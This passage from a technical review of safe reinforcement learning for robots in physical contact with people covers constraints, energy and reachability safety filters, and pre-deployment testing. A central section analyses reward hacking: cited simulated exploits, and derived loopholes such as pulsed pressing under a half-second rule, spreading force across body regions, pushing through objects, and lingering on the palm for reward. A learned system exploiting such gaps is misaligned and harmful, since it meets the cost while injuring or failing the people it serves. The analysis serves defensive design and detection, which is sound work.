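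The multiplier $\lambda$ falls just as slowly. If every grasp is gentle, it drops by only 0.001 per update, so once it has risen too high, the robot stays overcautious for a long time. With a budget of zero, $\lambda$ can never fall, because the cost is never negative. Every accidental breach then raises $\lambda$ permanently, and the robot may eventually stop reaching for the hand.

As a result, the cost overshoots the budget and then oscillates around it, as Ding and colleagues describe. Part of the lag is deliberate, because their proof that training converges requires the multiplier $\lambda$ to change ever more slowly relative to the policy. To reduce the lag, their method adds a quadratic penalty, $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\max(0,J_C-d)^2$, which acts immediately. In the example, a $\beta$ above about 83 would make the gentle grasp better from the first update. The method also raises $\lambda$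 whenever the cost has grown since the last update, even if it is still within budget.

The method reportedly improved success and lowered the peak force when a real robot assembled gears. The proof assumes that the estimates of cost and reward are right on average, with limited noise. In practice, estimates of rare, severe contacts are very noisy, so random error may change a multiplier as much as the policy does.

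Mulkana and colleagues compared their penalty with two constrained methods. SAC-Lagrangian adds a multiplier to the algorithm they used with their penalty. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) changes the policy in small steps, each chosen to keep the estimated cost within budget. The forces in the table are averages with standard deviations.

| Method | Success | Time (s) | Force (N) | Episodes over 50 N |
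|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force penalty | 87.2% | 0.50 | 9.9 ± 14.7 | 0.20% |
| CPO | 33.3% | 0.35 | 6.1 ± 44.0 | 2.41% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 55.6% | 1.08 | 14.8 ± 29.6 | 0.20% |

A robot that seldom reaches the hand has few chances to press on it. If all the breaches happened in successful episodes, about 7 per cent of CPO's successful episodes exceeded the limit, compared with 0.4 per cent for SAC-Lagrangian and 0.2 per cent for the penalty. CPO has the lowest average force and by far the widest spread, so it probably made no contact in many episodes and hit the hand very hard in a few.

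The comparison is weak evidence against constraints in general. The researchers tried five weightings of their own reward but don't report the cost or budget they used for the other two methods. Their counts don't agree either. They list one breach in 1,000 episodes for the penalty and seven for CPO, which would be 0.1 and 0.7 per cent. The penalty and SAC-Lagrangian had one breach each, so the results don't show which is safer, although the penalty clearly did better at the task.

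### What the energy filter secures

The researchers added the filter only after training. It belongs to a family called control barrier functions, which keep a chosen quantity from going below zero. Here the quantity is the unused part of an energy allowance:

$$h=E_{\max}-\tfrac12 m\lVert v\rVert^2,\qquad -m\,v^{\top}u+\alpha_h h\ge 0$$

Here $v$ is the gripper's velocity, $u$ is its acceleration, and $\alpha_h$ sets how quickly the gripper may use up the allowance. As the energy nears $E_{\max}$, the acceleration allowed in the direction of travel shrinks to zero. In practice, the program smooths each command and scales it down if it is too fast, without changing its direction.

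This enforces a limit on energy. Mulkana and colleagues claim that it also keeps the force below 50 newtons, but the standard's hand model does not support this. At the 0.80 metres per second that the filter permits, the two-mass formula predicts 133 newtons on a free hand and 212 on a clamped one. To hold the force to 50 newtons, the energy allowance would have to fall from 0.30 joules to about 0.04 for a free hand and 0.017 for a clamped one.

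The assumed mass of 0.93 kilograms is also doubtful, because it is roughly the weight of the gripper without the arm. If the effective mass were 3 kilograms, the permitted speed would produce 156 newtons on a free hand and 381 newtons on a clamped one. The standard's force limits for the hand are higher than the researchers' limit of 50 newtons, so even at the higher mass the filter would keep a blunt impact within the standard's limits if the hand were free, but not if it were clamped.

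The real forces stayed below 10 newtons. According to the same formula, a 0.93-kilogram gripper exerts 10 newtons on a free hand when it arrives at about 0.06 metres per second. That speed is far below the cap, so the cap was probably inactive at the moment of contact. The learned slowdown, the smoothing of the commands and the yielding hands may all have helped keep the forces low, but only trials that removed them one at a time could separate their effects.

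The twelve participants each offered five objects three times in each of two positions. The peak force stayed below 7 newtons in 95 per cent of the handovers, and the cylinder and the screw produced the highest typical forces. The wrist sensor took 250 readings a second, so it could have missed up to about 40 per cent of a sharp peak. Even then, every handover would have stayed below 17 newtons. The statistics reported for the effects of object and position fit eight participants instead of twelve, so those two findings may rest on only 240 handovers.

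### A filter that predicts where people could be

An energy cap slows the robot even when nobody is near. A filter that knows where people are can wait until contact becomes possible. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, built a filter of this kind for a learned policy. The policy chooses new target angles for the joints every 0.2 seconds, and the filter checks the motion every 4 milliseconds:

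1. It plans the next short piece of the intended motion, followed by a braking manoeuvre that ends in a full stop on the same path.
2. It computes the space that the robot could occupy during this plan, and the space that a person could reach in the same time if no body part moves faster than 2 metres per second. These are the reachable sets.
3. If the two sets do not overlap, the robot carries out the next piece. If they do, it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

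The robot starts at rest and always has a checked braking manoeuvre it can use, so after each safe step another safe step is guaranteed to be possible. This version is a form of speed and separation monitoring, so it cannot complete the palm handover.

The SARA shield, presented in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, keeps this scheme but permits contact below an energy threshold. The threshold depends on the body region, on the shape of the tool and on whether the contact could clamp the person. The shield assumes clamping unless it can rule it out in one of these ways:

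- The body part cannot reach a fixed surface, or cannot touch two links of the robot at once.
- The gap stays wider than the body part, for which the shield uses a size that 95 per cent of people do not exceed.
- Every point of the robot link is moving away from the surface.
- The robot's construction prevents the two links from trapping anything.

If two hands might lie on top of each other, the shield treats them as one thicker body part. In the palm handover, a gripper descending towards a hand on a workbench would have to meet the clamped threshold. The free threshold would apply high above the bench, provided that the gripper can stop before the gap is as narrow as a hand.

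The table gives some of the thresholds in joules. The speeds in brackets are for an effective mass of 4.26 kilograms, the value for the robot in one of the paper's tests.

| Body region | Blunt, clamped or free | Sharp corner, clamped | Sharp corner, free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 (0.48 m/s) | 0.02 (0.10 m/s) | 0.375 (0.42 m/s) |
| Upper arm | 1.5 (0.84 m/s) | 0.02 (0.10 m/s) | 0.2 (0.31 m/s) |
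| Chest | 1.6 (0.87 m/s) | 0.02 (0.10 m/s) | 0.2 (0.31 m/s) |
| Face | 0.11 (0.23 m/s) | 0.02 (0.10 m/s) | 0.11 (0.23 m/s) |

To measure how much the shield slows a robot, the researchers recorded six people doing five tasks at a table, such as stacking blocks and driving screws. They then simulated a robot moving back and forth between two points in the same space. The table below shows how much of its path the robot covered with a blunt gripper, compared with a robot that had no filter.

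| Method | Path covered |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last safe moment before contact | 59.2% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamped | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

In the recordings, the robot stood still and people had no reason to react to it. A real trial with a moving robot gave similar figures, 93.7 per cent for the shield and 55.9 per cent for stopping at the last safe moment.

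The gain over stopping is convincing, but the ten points credited to recognising clamped contact are puzzling. The thresholds for blunt contact are the same whether the person is clamped or free, so recognising clamping should make no difference with a blunt gripper. Yet the paper reports almost the same gain for blunt and sharp tools and does not explain why.

### How far the guarantee reaches

The researchers pressed the robot against a force-measuring device 100 times, with four tool shapes and settings for five body regions, and every peak force stayed within its limit. They gave the shield the imaginary body part's position, so the test covered the braking and the energy calculation but not the perception. For sharp tools, they derived the force limits from the shield's energy thresholds, so the measurements with those tools show only that the robot kept to the thresholds. The evidence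 that the thresholds prevent cuts comes from animal tissue.

For free contact, the robot struck a pendulum, and the researchers calculated the energy from how high the pendulum swung. Its energy never exceeded the threshold. They take this as confirmation that the robot's energy was also below the threshold, but a pendulum can receive less energy than the robot had. At the higher speeds the readings were far below the threshold, and the researchers acknowledge that their assumption of a perfectly elastic impact may be wrong. The result is therefore better evidence about the energy that reached the pendulum than about the robot's own energy.

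The proof assumes that a tracking system locates the person with a known maximum error and delay, and that the shield knows every surface that could trap someone. It also assumes that people can move at up to 1.6 metres per second when predicting where they could be, but that they do not add to the impact by moving into the robot. If a hand reaches at 1.6 metres per second towards a blunt gripper moving at the permitted 0.48, the two-mass formula predicts about 410 newtons for the robot in the table, which is above the hand's transient limit of 280. The formula predicts 95 newtons if the hand's own speed is left out.

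The shield covers only the first phase of a contact. Its threshold for blunt contact with the hand corresponds to 271 newtons on a clamped hand, which is acceptable as a brief peak but almost twice the limit for sustained pressing. In the tests, a force sensor at the gripper triggered a separate reaction within 0.1 seconds. Without such a release, a robot could pass the shield's check and then keep squeezing the hand.

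### Touching slowly and limiting power

A simpler way to permit contact is to slow the robot almost to a standstill first. Thumm, Trost and Althoff (2024) do this for the handover training tasks in *Human-Robot Gym*, where the filter reduces the robot's speed to 5 millimetres per second before it can touch a person. They expect this to make contact painless. They are right about the impact, which would exert only about 3 newtons on a clamped hand even with the Panda arm's effective mass.

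Even at 5 millimetres per second, if the arm kept pressing along its planned path into a clamped hand with the standard's stiffness, the force would pass 140 newtons in under 0.4 seconds. The low speed also makes the task slow, since the last five centimetres would take ten seconds. Thumm and colleagues found that none of the learning methods they tried solved the task in which a person hands the robot an object. They cite the difficult grasping and the moving person as reasons, and the slow final approach may also have contributed.

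An energy tank limits the energy that the robot's commands can put into a contact. Huang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness*, used one both while the robot learned and afterwards. At each step of length $\Delta t$, their program computes the mechanical power $p_t$ of the command, which is force times speed, and multiplies the command by a factor $\gamma_t$ between 0 and 1:

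$$\gamma_t=\min\left(1,\;\frac{P_{\max}}{p_t},\;\frac{E_t}{p_t\,\Delta t}\right),\qquad E_{t+1}=\max\big(0,\;E_t-\gamma_t\,p_t\,\Delta t\big)$$

$P_{\max}$ is the highest permitted power, and $E_t$ is the energy left in the tank. As printed, the tank only drains, so a robot that has used up its energy can do nothing more until the next attempt.

Huang and colleagues compared two kinds of policy with the same tank. One chose a new velocity at every step, and the other adjusted a smooth curve for the whole movement. When a real arm slid a peg through a maze, the smooth policy succeeded in 89 per cent of attempts and the stepwise policy in 60 per cent. The 95th percentile of the force was 8.5 newtons with the smooth policy and 11.2 with the stepwise one. The tank reduced overloads but did not eliminate them, as the smooth policy still exceeded the power limit 2.3 per cent of the time.

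These experiments involved boxes and mazes. Also, limiting power does not limit contact force. A gripper delivers 5 watts whether it presses with 50 newtons at 0.1 metres per second or with 500 newtons at 0.01. The tank would permit a very large force against a clamped hand, because the gripper hardly moves. The tank would need a separate force limit for each body region.

### Learning with the filter switched on

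A filter can be used during training, as in *Human-Robot Gym*, or added afterwards, as in the palm handover. Thumm and Althoff trained the same learner with and without their filter in a simulation that included a recording of a person working at a table. With random targets, the unfiltered learner had a dangerous collision in about 20 per cent of episodes and the filtered one had none. Both reached the target in about 65 per cent of episodes, although the unfiltered learner improved slightly faster.

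In a second task, the person stood in the direct path to the target. The robot trained with the filter learned to go around, while the one trained without it never learned to reach the target and still collided in about a quarter of episodes late in training. A collision ended the episode, so the unfiltered robot rarely got past the person during training. With the filter, the robot stopped instead and could try another way.

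The reward may have exaggerated this difference. The learner lost one point per step until it reached the target. After discounting, it lost about 10 points if it collided after ten steps, but 63 if it avoided the person for all 100 steps without reaching the target. The researchers also tried a large collision penalty, which did not help, so the reward can't be the whole explanation.

Training under a safety filter can keep a policy from learning about the contact limits, because the filter acts as part of its environment. When an action would have struck a person, the robot brakes instead, so the policy learns only that such actions waste time. If the filter works perfectly, the contact cost is zero in every episode, a multiplier that starts at zero stays there, and the policy learns nothing from the contact limits. If the filter later fails because a camera loses sight of a hand, the policy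 may be no gentler than one trained without any contact cost.

One remedy is to charge the learner for each correction:

$$c_{\text{filter}}=\lVert a_{\text{policy}}-a_{\text{executed}}\rVert$$

The cost is the difference between the action the policy proposed and the one the robot carried out. This encourages the policy to propose safe actions itself. Fewer corrections also make the robot's work smoother, since Huang and colleagues found that frequent interventions by the tank made their stepwise policy hesitant. The weight on this cost has to be chosen carefully, because a robot can also avoid corrections by staying away from people.

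Adding the filter only after training avoids this dependence, but the policy will not have been trained with the filter's corrections. Mulkana and colleagues attribute part of their robot's positioning error to the filter. A reasonable compromise is to train first in simulation without a filter, so that the policy can learn from the contact cost, and then to continue training with the filter and a penalty for corrections.

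The order matters because it determines who is exposed to the robot's mistakes. Thumm and Althoff's training ran for 6,000 episodes, so a collision rate of 20 per cent means about 1,200 dangerous collisions, all with an animated figure. A robot that learned the same way beside a worker would hit the worker instead. Lagrangian training is particularly unsuitable there, since the multiplier rises only after the robot has exceeded the constraint limit, and each breach would be a contact with a real person.

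A robot that continues to learn among people therefore needs a working filter before its first attempt. To count as a safety function, the filter would also need reliable sensors, computers and software. The SARA shield relied on a laboratory motion-capture system, which few factories have. Unlike study volunteers, who can agree to the remaining risk and stop when they like, a worker on a shift may not know that the robot is still learning.

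## Finding policies that meet the cost without protecting people

A learning algorithm reduces the computed cost, which is only a proxy for harm. Suppose a robot can reach a person's palm in 1.2 seconds by going around the chest, or in 0.9 seconds by pushing the chest aside with 110 newtons. The chest's limit for sustained pressing is 140 newtons, and the smooth cost starts at 80 per cent of that limit, so it is zero for both movements. The algorithm converges on the push because it is quicker.

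Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. Proxy gaming is the more exact name here, because the cost stands in for injury. It requires no intention to evade the limits, since trial and error keeps whatever scores well. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, cite a strict definition under which a proxy is unhackable only if improving it can never make the true objective worse. The contact cost does not meet this definition, because replacing the detour with the push improves the score but shoves the person.

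### Cases in simulated robots

A short literature search found no published case of a robot reducing a cost based on the contact limits without protecting people. Few researchers have trained robots with such costs, so the lack of cases is weak evidence that trained robots would avoid this. The closest cases come from simulations that involve no contact with people.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects examples from evolutionary search, which differs from reinforcement learning but also keeps whatever scores well. In one, a program searched for a six-legged robot's fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. The researchers thought the robot couldn't walk without using its feet, but it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Similarly, if a cost function penalizes only the gripper's contact force, a robot could press against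 a person with its elbow without penalty.

In another example, a program had to brake landing aircraft without putting too much force on the plane and pilot. It applied a force so large that it overflowed the computer's number format, so the simulator sometimes recorded the force as zero and gave a perfect score. Simulated soft creatures exploited the simulator's time step by shrinking to a few cells, which made the steps longer. They then sank into the ground between steps and were propelled by the force that pushed them out.

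*ConCent* (2026), a paper on matching simulated contact to a real demonstration, describes a similar problem in robot learning. Training in simulation often produces policies that exploit unrealistic contacts and then fail on real robots.

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) removed the penalty on a simulated humanoid's waist joint, and the waist twisted to its 45-degree limit and stayed there at every step. The logs showed a higher reward for this policy than for the corrected one (27.4 versus 25.7) and fewer falls (2.8 per cent of cases versus 5.3).

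The same robot was supposed to learn to lift a leg. The training program made the task harder whenever the tracking error, averaged over joints and time, was below 0.25 radians. The average was 0.06 to 0.07 radians even though the hip missed its target by 59 degrees and the robot kept both feet on the ground. These results come from one robot and one training run, but averaging would hide a large, brief contact force in the same way. If only one of ten robot links makes contact, pressing with 300 newtons for 5 per cent of an attempt, the average force over links and time is 1.5 newtons.

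How closely learners approach a limit depends on the method. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared constrained learning methods on simulated robots, with a cost budget of 25 per episode. For three of the methods, the cost stayed close to the budget under most settings. But in two tasks where PPO-Lagrangian used most of its budget, SAC-Lagrangian averaged costs of only 5.4 and 0.4.

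### Loopholes in the contact costs

The following loopholes are derived from the cost formulas, not from observed behaviour.

Touches just under the limit are the simplest. The excess cost does nothing to prevent them, and the smooth cost discourages them only in part. Suppose each unit of load ratio $u$ saves time worth $g$ points, and the cost has a weight of $\lambda$. The learner then maximises

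$$g\,u-\lambda\left(\frac{u-0.8}{0.2}\right)^2\quad\Rightarrow\quad u^*=0.8+\frac{g}{50\,\lambda}$$

If $g/\lambda$ is 5, the robot settles at 90 per cent of the limit, and if $g/\lambda$ is 10, it settles at the limit. Bora proves a similar result for rewards that are flat around their target, where even a small steady incentive moves the robot away from the target. Neither cost limits how many such touches the robot makes.

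The half-second rule lets a robot press harder at zero cost if it releases the hand in time. If a safety function guarantees that the robot will let go, the cost for the palm handover applies the transient limit of 280 newtons to a clamped hand for the first half-second. The robot can then press with 224 newtons for 0.48 seconds, lift off for 0.5 seconds and repeat this about 61 times a minute at zero cost. A continuous press has zero cost only up to 112 newtons. Repeated pressing hardly works on an unclamped hand, because 224 newtons would knock the hand away almost at once.

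A policy can avoid any cost that treats body regions separately by spreading the load across them. A robot arm leaning on the chest, upper arm and lower arm at 80 per cent of each limit applies 112, 120 and 128 newtons, a total of 360 newtons, again at zero cost. A cost calculated separately for each robot link protects people even less, because several links could each stay under the limit while together overloading the same forearm, like the two fingertips on the palm in the earlier example.

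The robot can also lower the cost by moving the contact to a region with a higher limit. A sustained push of 120 newtons on the face has a load ratio of 1.85 and a smooth cost of 27. On the neck, where the limit is 150 newtons, the ratio is 0.80 and the cost is zero. The neck limits do not apply to the throat, so a program that labels the whole neck as one region permits 120 newtons on the windpipe.

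A cost function can miss some contact entirely. A learner tends to press where the sensors miss force, as with the under-reading skin pad on the upper arm. It can also press on a person through an object. In one task used by Tomilin and colleagues, a robot incurs a cost for entering a hazard, but not for pushing a block through it. If a contact cost counts only contact between robot and person, the robot could likewise shove a box into someone's hand without a penalty.

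Finally, the robot can push a person instead of striking them. The two-mass formula leaves out this kind of push, and costs on speed and kinetic energy fall to almost nothing if the robot slows down before contact and then pushes. A push of 110 newtons on the chest for half a second could set a 75-kilogram person moving at about 0.7 metres per second if nothing held them back.

Each behaviour would leave a trace if the designer records more than the cost.

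| Behaviour | Trace in the logs |
|---|---|
| Touches just under the limit | Peak load ratios pile up between 0.8 and 1, and touches per handover increase |
| Release before half a second | Contact times bunch just below 0.5 s, and the gaps between contacts match the timer's reset time |
| Load spread over links or regions | Total force rises while the highest load ratio stays level |
| Contact moved to another region | During training, contacts shift towards regions with higher limits, often near a boundary |
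| Contact at a blind spot or through an object | The person's hand moves, or motor torque rises, with no recorded contact |
| Pushing instead of striking | Contacts are long with low peaks, and the person's trunk moves with the robot |

A pile-up of forces near the onset of the cost may mean that the policy is gaming the cost, or that the task needs that much force. To distinguish the two, the designer can lower the onset from 0.8 to 0.7 and retrain. If the pile-up moves down too, the cost formula is probably the cause.

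The logs should come from running the policy without the random variation that learning algorithms add during training. In Bora's leg-lifting task, a measure of foot height reached 61 to 69 per cent of its target during training, but the policy never lifted the foot after he removed the variation. Random ankle movements had raised the measure by tipping the foot while it still carried about 360 newtons. To correct this, he counted height only while the foot carried less than 1 newton.

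### A reward for lingering on the palm

The reward in the palm handover also has a loophole. With the final force weight of 2, Mulkana and colleagues give the robot $2(50-F)$ points for every step in which it touches the hand with a force of $F$ newtons. A touch of 1 newton earns 98 points, so six steps of it earn more than the 500 points for reaching the object.

An attempt ends when the robot grasps the object, or after 150 steps. The grasp therefore cuts off any further points for touching. Suppose the gripper arrives at the palm with 100 steps left and touches it with 1 newton. With the discount factor of 0.99, and leaving out the smaller reward terms, its two options are worth

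$$\text{grasp at once: }500+98=598,\qquad \text{keep touching: }98\times\frac{1-0.99^{100}}{1-0.99}\approx 6{,}200$$

Lingering earns about ten times as many points as grasping. The gap would be larger if the program awarded the 500 points at every step with contact, which the published formula does not rule out. The robot cannot exploit this if the first touch always counts as a grasp, because the attempt then ends before it can collect more points. But touching the palm beside the screw might not count as a grasp.

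The robot's high success rate and average time of half a second suggest that it did not learn to linger. Of the five reward weightings, the one that gave no points for gentle contact produced the highest total reward, and a lingering policy would have scored far more, provided that each total included the policy's own force term. Either the first touch usually ended the attempt, or the robot never discovered that lingering would earn more reward.

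Lingering at 1 newton would not injure anyone, so the robot's safety record would look perfect, but the person would be left waiting. A total well above 600 points is a sign of lingering, because a prompt grasp cannot earn that many. Replacing $50-F$ with $-F$ removes the incentive to linger, since every touch then subtracts points. A hard grasp can still earn more points than it loses, though, so the contact limit still needs its own constraint.

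### Repairs and their gaps

Designers often add a penalty for each bad behaviour they foresee. *GeCCo* (2025), a controller for legged robots, penalises dragging feet. Because its task reward could encourage quick movements, it also penalises foot speeds above 1.75 metres per second while walking. Such penalties work only for behaviour that designers have foreseen, but broader changes can close several loopholes at once.

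One is a cost on accumulated load, which always uses the sustained limit $F_{\text{qs}}$:

$$L=\sum_t\frac{F_t}{F_{\text{qs}}}\,\Delta t$$

Timing the release no longer helps a policy meet the cost. The pulsed press of 224 newtons adds about 47 seconds of load per minute, while a handover at 10 newtons lasting half a second adds 0.04 seconds. With a cap of 1 second per handover, the pulsing would exceed the cap on its second press and the normal handover would stay under it. The value of the cap is still a guess because data on repeated loads are lacking. The peak cost is also still needed, since a blow of 1,000 newtons lasting 10 milliseconds adds only 0.07 seconds.

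Another fix is to cap the total force from all contacts, regardless of body region. If the designer sets the cap at 65 newtons, the limit for the face, the robot gains nothing by moving from the face to the neck, spreading the load or releasing early. This cap would not hinder the palm handover. However, it is still too high for an eye or the throat, and slightly above the 57 newtons that could unbalance a standing person. It also cannot limit forces that the sensors miss.

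A designer can also leave measures such as how far the person moves, the number of touches and the accumulated load out of the cost, and use them only as checks. Shihab and colleagues tested automatic checks of this kind in games, navigation tasks and simulated walking robots. One of their detectors raises an alarm when the correlation between the training reward and a separate true objective drops sharply. On 2,156 expert-labelled episodes, the full set of detectors found 81.7 per cent of the hacked episodes, and 78.4 per cent of its alarms were correct.

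These detectors would probably do worse on contact with people. For the walking robots, the true objective was energy efficiency, which a simulator can calculate. Nobody can calculate injury in the same way, so the check would compare one proxy with another. A check also becomes less reliable with use. If a designer trains 20 policies and keeps the one with the best check result, that choice favours policies that happen to satisfy the check, even though none of them was trained on it. Bora makes this point about the tests that decide when a robot moves on to harder training.

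Designers can also plant a loophole. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) does this in text games, where a program can determine with certainty whether an agent has taken the shortcut. For a robot arm, the designer could exclude a patch covering 5 per cent of the arm's surface from the cost. If the patch's share of contacts keeps growing during training, the learner is probably shifting contact there because it adds nothing to the cost. This would reveal a tendency to exploit gaps in the cost, but it would not locate the unplanned ones.

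### Filters and weak robots

Gaming the cost would hardly matter if a hard filter or a light, slow robot kept every contact harmless. The filter in the palm handover addresses only fast impacts, because it caps kinetic energy but not pressing force, contact time or the number of touches. Mulkana and colleagues also added the filter after training, so their trials cannot show whether a policy trained with it would learn to get around it.

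A robot that is light, slow and weak does better. Suppose it has an effective mass $m$ of 1 kilogram, moves at 0.1 metres per second and hits a clamped face with a stiffness $k$ of 75 newtons per millimetre. If the motors push with a constant force $F_m$ from first contact and nothing absorbs energy, the peak force is

$$F_{\text{peak}}=F_m+\sqrt{F_m^2+k\,m\,v^2}$$

With a motor force of 25 newtons, the peak contact force is 62 newtons, just below the face's limit. With a motor force of 50 newtons, the peak is 107 newtons, so a light, slow robot can still exceed that limit if its motors are strong. At 25 newtons, the robot gains nothing by moving the contact to another body region or timing the release, because a single contact cannot reach even the lowest force limit.

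The force limit has to hold along the whole arm. A torque limit of 20 newton metres at the shoulder joint allows 25 newtons at a reach of 0.8 metres, but 100 newtons at 0.2 metres. A learner that benefits from pushing hard could therefore push with the part of the arm closest to the base. The designer has to set the torque limit for the point closest to the base that a person can touch, or cover that part of the arm.

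Even 25 newtons is too much through a screw tip. Eyes, the throat and skin under prolonged pressure also still need separate protection. But the engineer's reply is largely right for a palm handover with a blunt gripper and an enclosed screw tip, because the task needs little force.

Limiting the robot's strength helps much less when the task itself requires force. A robot that lifts a person's leg has to apply more than 100 newtons, so its designer cannot make it too weak to exploit loopholes in the cost function.

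## Testing a trained policy before it works near people

The designer has to find out what the trained policy does before anyone works beside the robot. The tests should start with the cheapest and least dangerous: a replay in a second simulator, then a search for the human movements that lead to the worst contact, then impacts on a measuring device, and finally supervised trials with people. Before testing, the designer should freeze the policy by switching off learning and random exploration, because the results apply only to the version tested.

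### Replay in a second simulator

Simulated peak forces depend partly on the contact model and time step, so a policy may be gentle only in the physics engine it was trained in. To check this, the designer can save the starting positions, human movements and robot actions from perhaps 1,000 simulated handovers and rerun them in an engine with a different contact model. Replaying the recorded actions tests only the force calculation, while letting the policy choose its actions again also shows whether its behaviour changes.

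For the 1-kilogram gripper in the earlier example, a rigid engine running at 60 steps a second computes less than a quarter of the tissue spring's force, so a replay with the spring would reveal the underestimate. Agreement between the engines is weaker evidence, because both will compute the same wrong force if the designer gives them the same wrong stiffness or robot mass.

He and colleagues suggest using their care simulation as a safety screen before deployment. The screen should count attempts without contact separately. In 106 of the 140 attempts in their study, π0.5 never touched the person, so no limit was breached, but those attempts provide no evidence about how hard the robot presses.

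### Searching for the worst human movement

*HARP-Bench* (2026) measures how learned policies behave around a moving simulated person in 37 tasks. Of the four policies tested, the general-purpose robot model π0 had the highest success rate, at 19 per cent. ACT had the lowest collision rate but still touched the person in about 10 per cent of episodes. These rates depend on which human movements the designer simulates. A worst-case search instead looks for movements that make the robot dangerous.

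Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*, searched for dangerous worker behaviour in a simulated factory cell with a robot arm and a mobile robot. The worker performs six actions in a row, chosen from four types, which gives 4,096 sequences. Removing impossible ones, such as putting down a part before picking it up, leaves 266. The program also varies walking speed and where the worker places the part. It scores each moment by

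$$r=\begin{cases}0 & v_R<v_{\text{crit}}\\ e^{-d} & v_R\ge v_{\text{crit}},\ d>0\\ 1+F/F_{\max} & v_R\ge v_{\text{crit}},\ d=0\end{cases}$$

Here $v_R$ is the robot's speed, $d$ its distance from the worker, $F$ the estimated collision force and $F_{\max}$ the limit for the body region. The threshold $v_{\text{crit}}$ is typically 0.25 metres per second. The program first simulates the sequences with normal speed and placement, then adjusts both to make the riskiest sequences even riskier.

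With 500 simulation runs, this guided search found an average of 34 hazardous sequences, compared with 27 for random sampling. With 300 runs, both found about 17, but those from the guided search were closer to the normal workflow and therefore more plausible. The search found safety flaws that the researchers had deliberately built into the cell, so the results don't show how many it would miss in a real workplace.

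This method needs two changes for a learned policy. The score is zero whenever the robot moves slower than the threshold, even if it is pressing on a clamped hand, so the load ratio should replace the score as soon as there is contact. Huck and colleagues assume that the robot always reacts the same way to a given worker behaviour, because industrial robots are usually pre-programmed. A frozen policy gives the same action for the same input, but sensor noise changes the input, so each human movement should be tested in several runs.

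For the palm handover, the search could vary the hand's height above the workbench, its tilt and speed, the moment it moves, and the position of the person's face and other hand. The earlier *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) keeps the number of combinations manageable by building the person's actions step by step and checking whether the arm can reach the robot.

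Almost any policy will fail if the simulated person can move in bizarre ways. He, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, therefore penalise unnatural movement. Applied to contact, their method would look for the human behaviour

$$h^*=\arg\max_h\;\big[\,U(\pi,h)-\lambda\,D(h)\,\big]$$

where $U$ is the highest load ratio that policy $\pi$ produces with behaviour $h$, and $D$ measures how far $h$ departs from normal movement. Repeating the search with different weights $\lambda$ shows how unusual a movement has to be before the robot fails.

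One study tested a simulated robot that scratches an itch on a person's arm. The robot succeeded in nearly every attempt with the simulated person it had trained with, but a search for natural-looking movements that would make it fail found many. Eight novices and one of the researchers, who tried to make the robot collide, then worked with it in virtual reality. Among equally natural movements, the search found worse failures than any of them did. However, the researcher could make one policy fail by extending an arm, which sent the robot into an unstable rotation.

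Further training on the failures made the robot more robust without lowering its success rate. However, the same kind of search produced both the training examples and the test cases, so a designer should keep some human movements out of training to make the final test independent.

The search can prove that a policy is unsafe but not that it is safe. The itch-scratching study took its standard of natural movement from a simulated person and assessed individual moments without accounting for the order of movements. *HRIBench* (2026), another simulated test of robots working with people, warns that its avatars cannot fully capture the variability and ambiguity of real behaviour. The share of failures in a search also does not estimate how often they would happen at work, because the search is designed to find them.

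### Impacts on a measuring device

The measuring device replaces the simulated force with a measured one. A spring gives it the stiffness of a body region, a soft layer imitates the skin and flesh, and a pressure-sensitive film records how the force spreads. ISO/PAS 5672 (ISO, 2023) describes how to take and analyse these measurements. It does not cover friction, shearing or falls, or how to identify the contacts that need testing, which is the hardest part of testing a learned policy.

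When a robot runs a fixed program, an engineer can follow its path and place the device where a hand might get caught. A learned policy changes the robot's path in response to the observed hand position, so the engineer should test contacts found by the worst-case search and others chosen at random. The engineer also needs to give the policy the device's position in place of the hand's, or the robot may never approach the device. This is easy when the policy receives coordinates but harder when it receives camera images, because the device does not look like a hand.

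Impact forces vary so much across a robot's workspace that testing one posture is not enough, and Svarny and colleagues call measurements at the actual workplace indispensable.

Repeated measurements at one point can also vary. If readings were normally distributed with the average and spread of the 60 impacts in *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, 17 per cent would exceed 140 newtons, yet there would be a 57 per cent chance that three readings in a row all passed. A comparison by DGUV found that readings from different manufacturers' instruments typically differ by 5 to 10 per cent, so 130 newtons on one device could be 143 on another.

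The device also affects how to interpret a test for a free hand. DGUV calls for a fixed device even for this test, so the measured force is higher than it would be on a hand that recoils. ISO allows either a movable device or a fixed one with a conversion. In the two-mass model, the conversion divides the reading by $\sqrt{1+m_R/m_H}$, the ratio of clamped to free force. The converted force depends on the assumed masses, so it is less direct evidence than the reading.

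Each contact needs two kinds of measurement. Running the policy shows how hard the robot normally presses. Replacing the policy with the fastest and strongest movement that the safety functions allow shows how hard the robot could press if the policy behaved badly, and this is the force that counts under the DGUV rule. Both are needed even if the arm has built-in force limits. A US technical report by the industry association RIA (2018) warns against considering such a robot safe "out of the box", because it is only one component of the application.

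### Supervised trials with people

Trials with people show how they move and react, which neither a simulator nor a spring can reproduce. These trials should begin at low speed, with a blunt gripper, an independent safety filter and a stop button within the participant's reach. The robot should log both the action the policy proposes and the action the filter allows. The log shows how often the policy would have exceeded the filter's limits, without exposing anyone to the unfiltered action. It cannot show what would have happened after an unfiltered action, because the filter changed the course of the trial.

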